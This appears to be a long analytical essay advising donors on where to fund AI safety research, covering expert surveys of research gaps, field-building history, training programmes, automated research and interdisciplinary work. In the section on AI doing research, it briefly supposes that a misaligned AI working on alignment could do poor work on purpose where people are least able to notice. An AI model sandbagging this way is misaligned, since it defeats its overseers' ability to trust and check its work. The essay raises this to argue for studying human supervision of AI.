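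The researchers were also judging their own subjects. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written leading papers on the survey's topics, then asked them to rate the areas they knew best, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable. IAPS, the think tank that published the survey, describes some of the top areas as undercapitalised relative to the risk in *Expert Survey*, its short summary of the results. This is an opinion, because the survey didn't collect data on spending.

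Multiplying agreement scores is also a poor substitute for multiplying real ratios. Someone who gives one topic a 5 and another a 4 may believe the first is ten times as important, but the scores make it only 25% more important.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, tried to correct for this when they compared 68 projects in AI security. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Gekker and colleagues then converted the ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the descriptions the experts had been given. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and researchers searched for existing projects with the same aim. The final score was:

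Cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

The 1 represents the new project, which shares the credit equally with all the existing ones. Effort roughly stands in for tractability here, and the number of existing projects stands in for neglectedness.

The results include a case where the more important project was less cost-effective. The most important of the 68 projects was a US national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI, for example by threatening sanctions. It scored 46.89 for importance but only 0.18 for cost-effectiveness. An online hub of security guides and training materials scored only 8.75 for importance, but its cost-effectiveness score of 2.29 was the highest of all.

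A government may still have reason to work on deterrence, but the hub suits a donor with $100,000, who could do very little about national strategy. The hub's score is also sensitive to small changes in the data. On the converted scale, a top rating from one of the 14 experts adds about 7 points to the average, so one enthusiast could account for most of the hub's 8.75. The count of existing projects ignores their size and misses confidential work. If the researchers found no existing project but overlooked one, the true score would be half of what they calculated.

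Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies scored well on both measures, with 36.83 for importance and 1.74 for cost-effectiveness. However, three people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits, and Irregular's staff helped design the scoring process. They disclosed this, and the research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. A donor should still want a second panel to confirm the result before relying on it.

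### Risks that a laboratory cannot fix

Both rankings start from a list of possible projects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) starts from harms instead, so it includes problems that most technical researchers do not study. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous reasons. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries and ran for three rounds in late 2025.

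The experts considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both take practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the average probability of catastrophe for four of the risks.

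| Risk | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With practical measures, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, along with environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

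These estimates are probably too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk are likely to be more worried than other experts, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The definition of catastrophe also makes it hard to compare risks. If a life is worth $10 million, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, 100 times the financial threshold. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore count as catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than one that mainly kills people.

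The difference between the two columns is the closest the study comes to measuring tractability. The risk from competition falls by more than half, and the risk from concentration of power by only about two-fifths. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures, so each expert may have imagined different ones. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask what any measure would cost. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

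The experts agreed more about who should act, giving high or primary responsibility for nearly every risk to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the affected public highly vulnerable, but only minimally or moderately responsible. In aviation and medicines, regulation and liability address similar externalities by pushing manufacturers to protect the public. Saeri and colleagues conclude that a developer's safety team cannot resolve some of the most persistent risks, which are matters for competition policy and labour protection.

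Three of the five risks that stayed above 10% (environmental harm, unemployment and concentration of power) are largely economic and political, which is a reason to look for gaps outside computer science. But a serious risk does not always need more research, because a government may already know how to tax a company or break it up and not want to.

Events can also change priorities without anyone calculating a score. The first *Singapore Consensus*, by Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025), was a technical research agenda that came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries. It had three parts, on assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling them afterwards. Societal resilience got one paragraph, at the end of the part on control. The 2026 edition made resilience a fourth part, because a growing number of accidents and cases of misuse had shown that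 prevention was not enough. By then the best downloadable models were only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, so dangerous abilities are likely to spread even if the leading companies are careful.

Neither edition ranks its topics, and the contributors to the second disagreed about which mattered most. Writers combined existing agendas into a draft and revised it after participants commented. This process is a good way to find out which topics many researchers accept as worth studying, but a poor way to choose between them, since nobody has to give up one topic to include another. Both editions left out policy research, although the 2025 edition called technical solutions "necessary but not sufficient" for safety.

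### Why the lists differ

O'Brien's researchers, Saeri's experts and the Singapore contributors all treat dangerous abilities as a leading concern. Controlling what AI agents do ranks near the top for O'Brien and Gekker and was a major subject in Singapore in 2026. O'Brien's and Gekker's panels also both consider confidential computing important, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it is running. O'Brien's researchers gave it 4.57 for importance but 3.43 for tractability. Gekker's experts ranked it among the ten most important projects, but its cost-effectiveness was only 0.02.

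This agreement would be more convincing if the studies were independent. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research gave feedback on O'Brien's survey, co-wrote Gekker's agenda and contributed to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*. Stephen Casper helped write both Singapore documents and co-wrote Saeri's study. The field is small, and its leading researchers read one another's work and advise one another.

The differences mostly come from who answered and what they could choose. Concentration of power was among the five most severe risks in Saeri's study, and O'Brien's list of 105 areas included methods for preventing it. But fewer than three people gave that area a full rating, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped it from the ranking. They dropped 29 areas for this reason, including every one on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. Of the 43 respondents who described themselves, about 36 worked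 in machine learning or computer science and only about three in public policy. Someone who reads only the final ranking could easily mistake these omissions for a judgment by experts that the subjects are unimportant.

Other subjects, such as liability, insurance and inspections, were not on the list because O'Brien and colleagues left out governance and sociotechnical research to keep the survey manageable. The areas closest to economics were two on mechanism design, which ranked 56th and 64th out of 76, with no more than five ratings each. Both concern the incentives of AI agents, not those of the companies that build them. Gekker's workshop included government officials and allowed policy projects, one of which came out as the most important.

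The gaps a report identifies also depend on when it was written. O'Brien's survey dropped tests of whether AI can do AI research because too few people rated them. By 2026, the Singapore contributors wanted ways to measure how far companies had automated their research.

### The gaps by discipline

None of these studies compares the disciplines directly. The table combines their findings with evidence on each field's money, people and results. The last column separates data from opinion, and counts averaged expert ratings as opinion even when they look precise.

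| Discipline | Most likely gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Independent testing and monitoring of AI agents | Mostly opinion, with partial data on spending |
| Computer security | Expensive hardware to protect models | Opinion, from two panels that agree |
| Mathematics and theory | Unclear | Conflicting opinions |
| Economics | How competition changes companies' safety work | Opinion, but the lack of company data is a fact |
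| Law and political science | How to check and enforce rules | Opinion, with no count of the people involved |
| Psychology | How well people supervise and test AI | Some data from experiments, but opinion about priority |
| Ethics and political philosophy | What to do when people's values conflict | Opinion, from four ratings |
| Safety engineering | Investigating failures and recovering from them | Data on incidents, but opinion about priority |

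The best direct evidence of a gap comes from the 103 projects that the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted but did not fund in the Alignment Project and its systemic safety grants. Unlike an expert's rating, each of these proposals shows that reviewers saw some merit in the work and that somebody was ready to do it. The institute could make this evidence much more useful by publishing how many of the 103 projects came from each discipline.

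In machine learning, the gap may have narrowed since O'Brien's survey. All six of the survey's areas on interactions between AI agents ranked in the top 18, and Google DeepMind and its partners have since offered funding for this research. The clearest remaining need is independent testing.

The case for theory depends heavily on how long a donor is willing to wait. The researchers O'Brien surveyed ranked building provably safe AI systems 45th, and disagreed about it more than about any other area. The UK AI Security Institute, which rates theory higher, could still be right, because the survey asked about progress within two years and a useful proof may take ten.

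Economics and law probably have larger gaps than their absence from the technical rankings suggests. Saeri's experts assigned as much responsibility to governments and regulators as to developers, and few clients will pay a lawyer or an economist to study how regulators should fulfill it. This argument is reasonable, but nobody has measured how much such research would reduce any risk.

Psychologists might contribute most to the methods used to test AI systems, although this area isn't labelled as psychology. It ranked 14th in O'Brien's survey, with 14 or 15 ratings, while human–AI collaboration ranked only 57th. Several respondents wanted to borrow from experimental psychology when testing AI systems. Psychologists know how to check that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and how to rule out other explanations for a result, and many tests of AI models need both.

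The ethics topic of managing conflicts between values ranked tenth, but this is only a hint because just four people rated it. It does show that such a topic can rank alongside technical ones when it is on the list and somebody rates it.

A better study would ask computer scientists, economists, lawyers, psychologists and safety engineers to rate the same list of projects, each with a budget and an estimate of current spending. It would report how each profession rated its own projects and everyone else's. A legal project that computer scientists also rate highly would be a much safer choice than one that only lawyers support. Paying 200 experts $500 each would cost $100,000, less than the largest British systemic safety grant.

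## Can money build a research field in time?

Whichever gap a donor chooses, most of the people who could do the work are busy with something else. Donors usually assume that money will persuade them to switch fields. Economists have tested this assumption in other sciences, and several foundations have spent decades trying to build new fields.

### The price of changing direction

The best estimate of the cost comes from biomedicine. Scientists who apply to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually propose their own topics, but the NIH sometimes sets aside money for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020; summarised in Myers 2019) studied these cases by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the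 losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics. He knew how much each competition offered (usually $2–3 million), how far its topic was from each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists apply for a nearby topic but not for a distant one that offers the same money, the difference shows how much they dislike moving. For a 30% change in the content of their work, they would expect roughly $4 million, which is more than any common NIH grant. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an earlier draft, which put the price of a fairly small change at an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that closeness to a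 scientist's past work influenced the decision to apply much more than the amount of money did.

These sums probably overstate the cost for AI safety. The $4 million also covers the research itself. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and staff, while a lawyer or a theorist mostly needs time to read. The published article also finds that the NIH's targeted competitions attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

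The Alignment Project attracted hundreds of applicants with far smaller grants, probably because they had to change so little about their work. A complexity theorist, for example, could apply with a question in complexity theory. This recruits people cheaply, but it also makes it easy for applicants to relabel work they were going to do anyway. A funder who recruits this way needs reviewers who can tell whether the answer to an applicant's question would matter to anyone building or supervising an AI system.

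### Does the work suffer?

*Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) measures how far researchers move from their earlier work by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's papers from the previous three years. A score of 0 means the same mix of journals, and 1 means no overlap. If an economist's earlier papers cite journals A and B equally, and the new one cites B and C equally, the score is 0.5.

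Across 26 million papers, 7.4% of those closest to the author's earlier work were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. Some of this gap exists because researchers who move far from their earlier work differ from those who stay close to it, but about three-quarters of it remains in comparisons between papers by the same researcher.

Researchers might also move because their old work was going badly, so Hill and colleagues looked at scientists whose reason to move was outside their control. These scientists had repeatedly built on someone else's paper, which a journal later retracted. They moved further from their old work than similar scientists did, and their chance of writing a highly cited paper fell by 0.7 percentage points, a large drop when the average is 5%.

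The rush into Covid-19 research is the closest parallel to a sudden rush into AI safety. By May 2020, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about the disease, and their authors had moved unusually far from their earlier work. Covid papers generally appeared in better journals than other papers. But the 45% whose authors had moved furthest appeared, on average, in worse journals than non-Covid papers by researchers who had stayed close to their earlier work. Large teams, new co-authors and grants did not remove this disadvantage.

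Paying people to change fields may still be worth the money despite these results. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, and a mediocre paper on a neglected danger may do more good than an excellent one on a crowded topic. Hill and colleagues scored papers one at a time, and they leave open whether people who stay in their new field eventually catch up. The results are a better argument against grants of a year or two than against moving people at all, because the recipients of short grants may leave just as they become good at the work. They are also a reason to pair newcomers with people who know the subject, since papers by people who had moved far tended to draw little on established combinations of ideas.

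Moving people into a new field may be easier earlier in their careers. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large US university. More than a third of the applicants wanted to change field. The average change was associated with a 5.3% lower chance of admission, about the same difference as a slightly lower undergraduate grade. Those who changed field and enrolled took longer to graduate, but they published as much as other students and their papers were cited about as often.

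A recommendation from someone already in the new field seemed to remove most of the disadvantage in admissions, although this result was not statistically significant on the study's main measure. AI safety researchers could therefore help students from other disciplines by supervising a short project and writing them a recommendation, which costs almost nothing. The study covers only one university, and students who change field may differ from other students in ways that Xiang and colleagues could not measure.

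The drawback is time. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032 or later.

Personal contact also seems to help established researchers move to new topics. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* finds that scholars are more likely to take up a topic if they have already worked with people who study it, and the likelihood rises with the number of those collaborators. A donor could pay for an economist to spend a term with an alignment team, which would cost far less than $4 million. Prizes may also attract people. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* finds that topics that won a prize had about 40% more publications ten years later than similar topics that did not. But ten years is a long time to wait, and prize committees may pick topics that were about to grow anyway.

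### How Olin built law and economics

The best-known success in deliberate field-building is law and economics, which uses economics to study the effects of legal rules. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, credits much of the field's early success to one organiser, Henry Manne. Manne ran economics courses for law professors and federal judges, set up a research centre, and raised money for economics students to take law degrees. Of the 33 students on that programme, 16 found academic jobs. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his courses.

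The John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative American grant-maker, became the largest funder of law and economics. It spent more than $68 million on the field from 1977 to 2002, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's admiring account, *Olin Brings Economic Logic Into Our Legal System*. The foundation concentrated on leading law schools, expecting others to copy them. It paid for professorships, junior posts, conferences, student fellowships and a professional association. Stanford received $8.2 million in all, and its programme produced 296 working papers, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. After 18 years of support, Harvard received a final $10 million in 2003, which Harvard Law School (2003) called the largest foundation grant in its history.

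Starting the programmes took little of this money. Muehlhauser reports that Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, when eight more universities opened Olin-funded programmes or centres. Most of Olin's spending on the field therefore probably went to keeping programmes running. The foundation closed in 2005, as its founder had wished. The economist Robert Litan later told Fortune (2008) that the movement had lost both its funding and its momentum, though he also blamed scholars for making it too mathematical and hard to understand.

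Law and economics had advantages that AI safety may lack. Its early scholars found many easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. Many of the field's conclusions also suited business, which could afford to spread them. Economists and lawyers entering AI safety may find some easy problems too, because few people have looked, but companies are unlikely to fund research that recommends fining them.

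### A failure, and how donors corrected it

Other conservative legal projects of the same period did badly. In the 1970s donors spent millions of dollars on public-interest law firms meant to fight for free markets in court. The firms were organised by region and stayed close to local businesspeople, who often dropped their free-market principles when government intervention helped their own companies. The firms slowed some of their opponents' cases but had no programme of their own.

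In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a harsh report for one of the donors, the Scaife Foundation. He told donors to organise firms by issue, work mostly from Washington, depend less on business, and care more about winning over law students than about quick results. Several foundations stopped paying for the old approach. Two firms founded along these lines, in 1989 and 1991, later brought important cases to the Supreme Court, to a far greater extent than any of the first firms had. Muehlhauser takes this history from the political scientist Steven Teles, who thinks the donors succeeded because they made many different bets and dropped the ones that failed.

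AI safety groups that depend on money from AI companies and their staff could fall into the same trap as the early law firms.

Muehlhauser describes a different mistake in cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Its supporters sought publicity before they had done much science, and they belittled the biologists who studied freezing. Those biologists then kept cryonics supporters out of professional societies. Muehlhauser isn't sure how much difference this made, since cryonics may not work. But AI safety groups that want help from lawyers or sociologists should probably not tell them that their disciplines have missed the point.

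### How long other fields took

Bioethics, which studies moral questions in medicine and biology, grew faster and with less money than the field of law and economics. The table compares these two fields with conflict resolution, which the Hewlett Foundation supported for twenty years, and with geriatrics, the medical care of old people. The sums are not adjusted for inflation.

| Field | Money | Period | What happened |
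|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | $10–20 million from several funders | late 1960s to 1970s | no US medical school in a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics; 84% did by 1984 |
| Law and economics | more than $68 million from Olin | 1977–2002 | programmes at most leading US law schools |
| Conflict resolution | $160 million from Hewlett | twenty years from 1984 | almost 900 grants to more than 320 organisations |
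| Geriatrics | $451 million from the Hartford Foundation | early 1980s to 2012 | 560 grants for research, training and better care |

Hewlett spent more than twice as much as Olin, but the number of grants doesn't show how much conflict resolution improved. Muehlhauser is more confident about Hartford's effect on geriatrics. He thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, though he finds it hard to judge how efficiently Hartford spent its money.

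Bioethics probably grew quickly because it had little competition. The American Medical Association had largely left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience. When scandals and new technology forced courts and politicians to seek advice, bioethicists were the experts available. In Europe, where medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. AI has similar openings in a few areas, such as working out how an inspector could verify what a data centre is doing. There are far fewer in model testing, where AI companies already employ most of the experts.

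Muehlhauser, who was working for Open Philanthropy and looking for lessons about AI, concludes that the obvious ways to build a field (workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres) have often worked. But he chose cases partly because good histories of them existed, and people rarely write histories of fields that never grew, so the real success rate is likely to be lower. He also calls his accounts of every field except bioethics quick and impressionistic.

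AI safety has already received more money for field-building than several of these fields did. The $326 million in the table of events is an overestimate, but it is more than twice what Olin spent, even after doubling Olin's spending to account for inflation. However, each of the four fields took about ten years or more to develop, so a donor who expects dangerous AI within three years cannot rely on their example.

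### What training programmes can show

AI safety's own training programmes promise faster results. MATS places people who want to do AI safety research with an experienced researcher for a few months. PIBBSS has run fellowships for researchers from other sciences, such as biology and economics. Such programmes can easily count how many of their alumni now work in AI safety, but that count overstates their effect. Applicants already want to work in the field, and the programmes pick the most promising, many of whom would have found a way in without help.

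Suppose a programme trains 100 people at $50,000 each, and 80 of them go on to work in AI safety. The cost appears to be $62,500 per researcher. If 60 of the 80 would have joined the field anyway, the programme added only 20 people, at $250,000 each. If 75 would have, it added five, at $1 million each. The alumni figures are the same in both cases. Even 20 may be an overestimate if employers have a fixed number of jobs, because each graduate who gets one takes it from another applicant, and the field gains only the difference in quality between them. But a programme may also make people better researchers even if they would have joined the field without it, and a count of jobs doesn't measure that.

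A programme could run a better test, based on Myers's method, by ranking its applicants, admitting some of the borderline ones by lottery, and checking what everyone in the lottery is doing three years later. If 70% of those admitted by lottery and 50% of those rejected by it work in AI safety, the programme made a difference for about one in five. The UK AI Security Institute could also follow the 41 projects that it shortlisted for the Alignment Project but did not fund. If many of those applicants started the work anyway, the grants made less difference than they seem to have. Either study would cost little more than a survey, and a donor planning to spend tens of millions on training should ask for one first.

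### Can the field absorb much more?

Training more people also takes supervisors. Suppose that 150 of the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count are experienced enough to supervise, that each can take two newcomers at a time, and that a newcomer needs two years of guidance. The field could then train 150 people a year, or 25% of its size, no matter how much donors give. The supervision figures are invented, but the result is close to the growth of about 26% a year that McAleese's estimates imply for the technical field from 2022 to 2025.

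Donors can raise the limit. They could pay for managers to handle budgets, recruitment and paperwork, and if that let each supervisor take three newcomers instead of two, the field could train 225 people a year. They could also pay to recruit senior academics from other disciplines, who already know how to run a research group. These academics would suffer the penalty that Hill and colleagues found, but they could teach their students how to design a study or check a proof, and a partner from AI safety could help them choose questions that matter.

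AI safety could have far more money than researchers to fund. If it received 1% of what Anthropic's fund, employees and matching programme may give, that would be about $1.6 billion. At $300,000 a year per researcher, including overheads, this would employ 5,200 people for one year, almost five times as many as now work in the field. Spread over ten years, it would employ a much more realistic 520. At Myers's price of $4 million each, the same money would redirect about 400 biomedical scientists by 30%.

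Spending slowly is also risky, because the research may arrive after the systems it was meant to make safe. One compromise is to promise money for ten years but pay it out as groups show they can use it. Newcomers would then have the prospect of further funding, which the Alignment Project's single round didn't offer. Professorships and permanent research posts are expensive, but Olin paid for them, and they keep people in a field after donors lose interest. However, they are a poor investment if AI will soon do most of the research.

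### When AI does the research

In September 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day a person worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. OpenAI aims to safely build an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, 2026). If it succeeds, a donor might do more for safety by buying computing power for automated researchers than by training people who will be ready in 2032.

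A day of agent work may produce nothing usable, so the 3.1 figure is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. The gain depends largely on how long it takes a person to check the results. Suppose a task would take a researcher eight hours, and an agent gets it right half the time. If checking an attempt takes two hours, the researcher spends an average of four hours per correct result, half the time the task would take alone. If checking takes five hours, each correct result takes an average of ten hours, which is slower than working alone. More computing power doesn't help in the second case unless it makes the agents more reliable or the checking faster.

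This favours some disciplines much more than others. Software can check every step of a formal proof, but a mathematician still has to decide whether the theorem describes anything that matters for safety. Agents can also run many machine-learning experiments and compare the scores, as long as the test measures the right thing.

An AI agent can draft a legal memo on liability in minutes, and a lawyer can quickly confirm that the cases it cites exist, but judging whether a court would accept the argument takes nearly as much thought as writing it. In ethics there may be no agreed answer to check against. Psychologists can use AI to design an experiment, but they still have to recruit people and wait for them to take part. A safety engineer has to watch what happens during a shift change, and an economist needs company records that more computing power can't produce.

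AI agents can make honest mistakes, as those that helped investigate the Hugging Face breach did. A misaligned AI doing alignment research could also do poor work on purpose where people are least able to notice. Experiments on how well people supervise AI therefore become more useful as AI does more of the research.

AI may also add little in the areas where new disciplines are supposed to help. Musser (2026) reports in *Risky Business* that AI, like funding agencies and scientists, favours established lines of research over new ideas. A donor who buys only computing power may get much more of the work researchers already know how to do.

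Moving some money from training people to computing power still makes sense. Outside groups that work on agents, proofs or model testing could use much more computing power immediately, without finding new supervisors. Training large numbers of people to run routine experiments is the hardest spending to justify, since agents may take over that work before the trainees are good at it. People who can choose problems and judge results will stay useful for longer, but they usually learn by doing the routine work first, so a programme that dropped it entirely might produce nobody fit to check the agents. Donors could avoid some of this guesswork by giving research groups long grants and letting them decide each year how much to spend on salaries and how much on computing power.

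The right balance also depends on how fast AI develops. On the day OpenAI described its progress in automating research, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. If companies slow down, doctorates and professorships become a much better investment, because the people they fund will have time to contribute.

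## Does work across disciplines pay?

A donor who can pay for both a lawyer and a computer scientist still has to choose between separate grants and a joint one. With separate grants, each works on a question from their own discipline. The Alignment Project mostly works this way, since its complexity theorists can work without reading anything by its economists. A joint grant makes sense when neither person could reach the result alone.

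Feigenbaum and Weitzner (2025), in *SoK*, report that the main conference on computer science and law accepts only papers that need rigorous reasoning from both fields, so an ordinary legal article about software does not qualify. One of their examples concerns the EU's AI Act, which imposes transparency duties on companies whose systems create or alter content. The Act exempts systems from one of these duties if they only help with standard editing or do not "substantially alter" what the user put in. Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge compared this wording with how image processing works, and found it unclear whether the exemption covers Google's "best take", a popular photo-editing function. A lawyer or engineer working alone might have missed this problem, because it depends on both what the function does to a photo and how the law is worded.

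A joint result may contain nothing new in either field. Suppose the police have a warrant to read a suspect's encrypted messages, so the law clearly entitles them to search. Nobody knows whether a system could give them access without weakening everyone else's encryption. Feigenbaum and Weitzner would count an answer as research even if it required no new law or cryptography.

Using another field's tools is a weaker connection. *Oil & Water?* (2024) finds that as AI spreads through a scientific field, the field's AI papers become more like computer science and less like its other research. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) finds that almost 75% of papers that use AI cite computer science, but that they are no more likely than other papers to cite the remaining disciplines, except perhaps in parts of medicine. Both studies concern scientists who use AI, not people who study its safety, but they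 suggest that a sociologist who joins a machine-learning team may end up writing machine-learning papers.

### Fewer grants and papers, more citations

Proposals that span disciplines have more trouble getting funded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals to Australia's main scheme for basic research from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 fields and give the percentage of the project that belonged to each. Bromham and her colleagues turned these percentages into a score from 0, for a single field, to 1, for an even split between very distant fields. Their fitted curve implies that the success rate falls from about 20% at a score of 0 to about 15% at a score of 1. The difference remained after they allowed for the main field, the number of investigators and the university. They couldn't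 tell whether reviewers were unfair to the broader proposals or whether those proposals were weaker on average.

People who work across disciplines publish less. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) summarises a 2017 study by Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko, which covered 854 scientists at American research centres and about 32,000 of their articles. The researchers scored each article from 0 to 1, with higher scores for citing several fields that have little to do with one another. Scientists whose average score was 0.1 higher published 9.6% fewer papers but had 6.2% more citations. Their citations also varied more, with more highly cited papers and more rarely cited ones.

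If the 6.2% applies to each paper, the two effects nearly cancel out. A scientist with 50 papers averaging 20 citations each has 1,000 citations. With 9.6% fewer papers and 6.2% more citations per paper, the total would be about 960.

Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, examined which pairs of journals were cited together in 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair appeared with how often it would appear by chance. They classed a paper as conventional if its typical pair was more common than the typical pair in most papers, and as having unusual pairs if at least a tenth of its pairs were rarer than expected by chance. The table shows how many papers of each kind were among the most cited 5%.

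| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional overall | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional overall | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The best papers by this measure were mostly conventional with a few surprises. A study of how to monitor AI agents might fit the pattern if it drew mainly on machine learning and added some psychology on how people lose concentration. But the table doesn't show that adding odd references would improve an ordinary paper.

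Uzzi's study also isn't independent support for Leahey's result, because the two studies largely measure the same thing. *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2025) cites a comparison in which Uzzi's measure of unusual pairs correlated at 0.887 with the score Leahey used.

Studies of published papers can also make interdisciplinary work look better than it is, because if journals are harder on such work, only the best of it gets into print. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy avoided most of this problem by obtaining the decisions on 128,950 manuscripts, including rejected ones, submitted to 62 journals of a physics publisher. They measured how broad each manuscript's topic was from its title and abstract, and how broad its sources were from its references. Manuscripts with topics one standard deviation broader were 1.2 percentage points less likely to be accepted,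 while those with references one standard deviation broader were 0.9 points more likely. Broad topics did no worse than narrow ones when the references were broad too.

These effects are small. They may be larger for a paper on law and machine learning, since a physics publisher receives few manuscripts that combine such distant fields. The data also leave out many rejected manuscripts that were never published elsewhere.

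### What citations leave out

An interdisciplinary paper may get more citations simply because people in more fields might read it. Citations are also weak evidence of whether a company or a government changed anything because of the paper.

Counting papers and citations can miss much of what work across disciplines achieves, as it would for an antibiotic-resistance centre at the University of Copenhagen. The centre brought together several disciplines, including human and veterinary medicine. According to *A One Health Evaluation of the University of Copenhagen Research Centre*, it produced many papers within single disciplines and only "some" joint ones. But the joint work also led to guidelines for treating people and animals with antibiotics, and new Danish legislation refers directly to the centre's results.

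A funder of AI safety could keep a similar record, noting, for example, whether a developer changed a test because of the project or a regulator used the project's definition. This takes more work than counting citations, and a law can mention a study without relying on it.

### Are AI safety and AI ethics two closed camps?

Roytburg and Miller conducted the largest study of collaboration between AI safety and AI ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve computing conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. A language model then discarded papers that were mainly about something else, leaving 6,442. A paper counts as pure safety if all its keywords come from the safety list, pure ethics if they all come from the ethics list, and mixed otherwise. Each author's label combines the scores of their papers.

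Their main measure is homophily, the share of collaborations that join people of the same kind. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work on safety and have all written papers with one another. Dan, Eve and Finn work on ethics, and Eve has written with both Dan and Finn. Cara and Dan have also written together, which makes six ties in total. Five of the six join people in the same field, so homophily is 83%. Of the four ties that involve a safety researcher, three are within safety (75%). Of the three that involve an ethics researcher, two are within ethics (67%).

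Roytburg and Miller's results look almost the same, with homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is higher than the other two because a tie like Cara and Dan's counts once overall but lowers the figures for both camps.

The labels cause a serious problem, though, because under them a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together. Any such paper would change the label of at least one of them. If Cara and Dan's paper contains only safety keywords, Dan has now written a safety paper and becomes a mixed author, and if it contains only ethics keywords, Cara does. Homophily among pure authors would be 100% however people behaved. Since the reported figure is lower, Roytburg and Miller must have counted mixed authors as members of one camp or the other.

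Even then, two people who write a paper together both get its keywords, which makes their labels more alike. Roytburg and Miller checked their results by shuffling the labels at random, but this doesn't correct the bias, because shuffling breaks the link between people's labels and the papers they wrote. A fairer test would label each author by the papers they wrote before the collaboration.

There are also too many mixed authors for safety and ethics to be two closed camps. Of the 4,564 people in the author network, which includes only those with at least two papers, 51% are mixed, 27% are pure safety and 22% are pure ethics. But the keywords may exaggerate the overlap. The safety list contains "testing" and "validation", so an ethics paper about biased hiring software could count as mixed because it mentions testing the software. Finding out how many mixed papers really combine the two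 subjects would require reading a sample of them.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors account for 88.1% of these chains. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% to 5% of papers, but the detailed results count authors. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Almost any two groups in this network would depend on the same prolific authors, so the result is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular.

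Chain lengths are better evidence of a divide. Chains of five steps or fewer link 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. But they link only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so ethics researchers are about as far from one another as from safety researchers.

Safety and ethics research are probably somewhat divided, but the study doesn't show how deeply. It also covers only computing conferences, where many people who write about ethics are probably computer scientists themselves. Lawyers and economists mostly publish elsewhere, so a donor can't use the study to learn how often safety researchers work with them.

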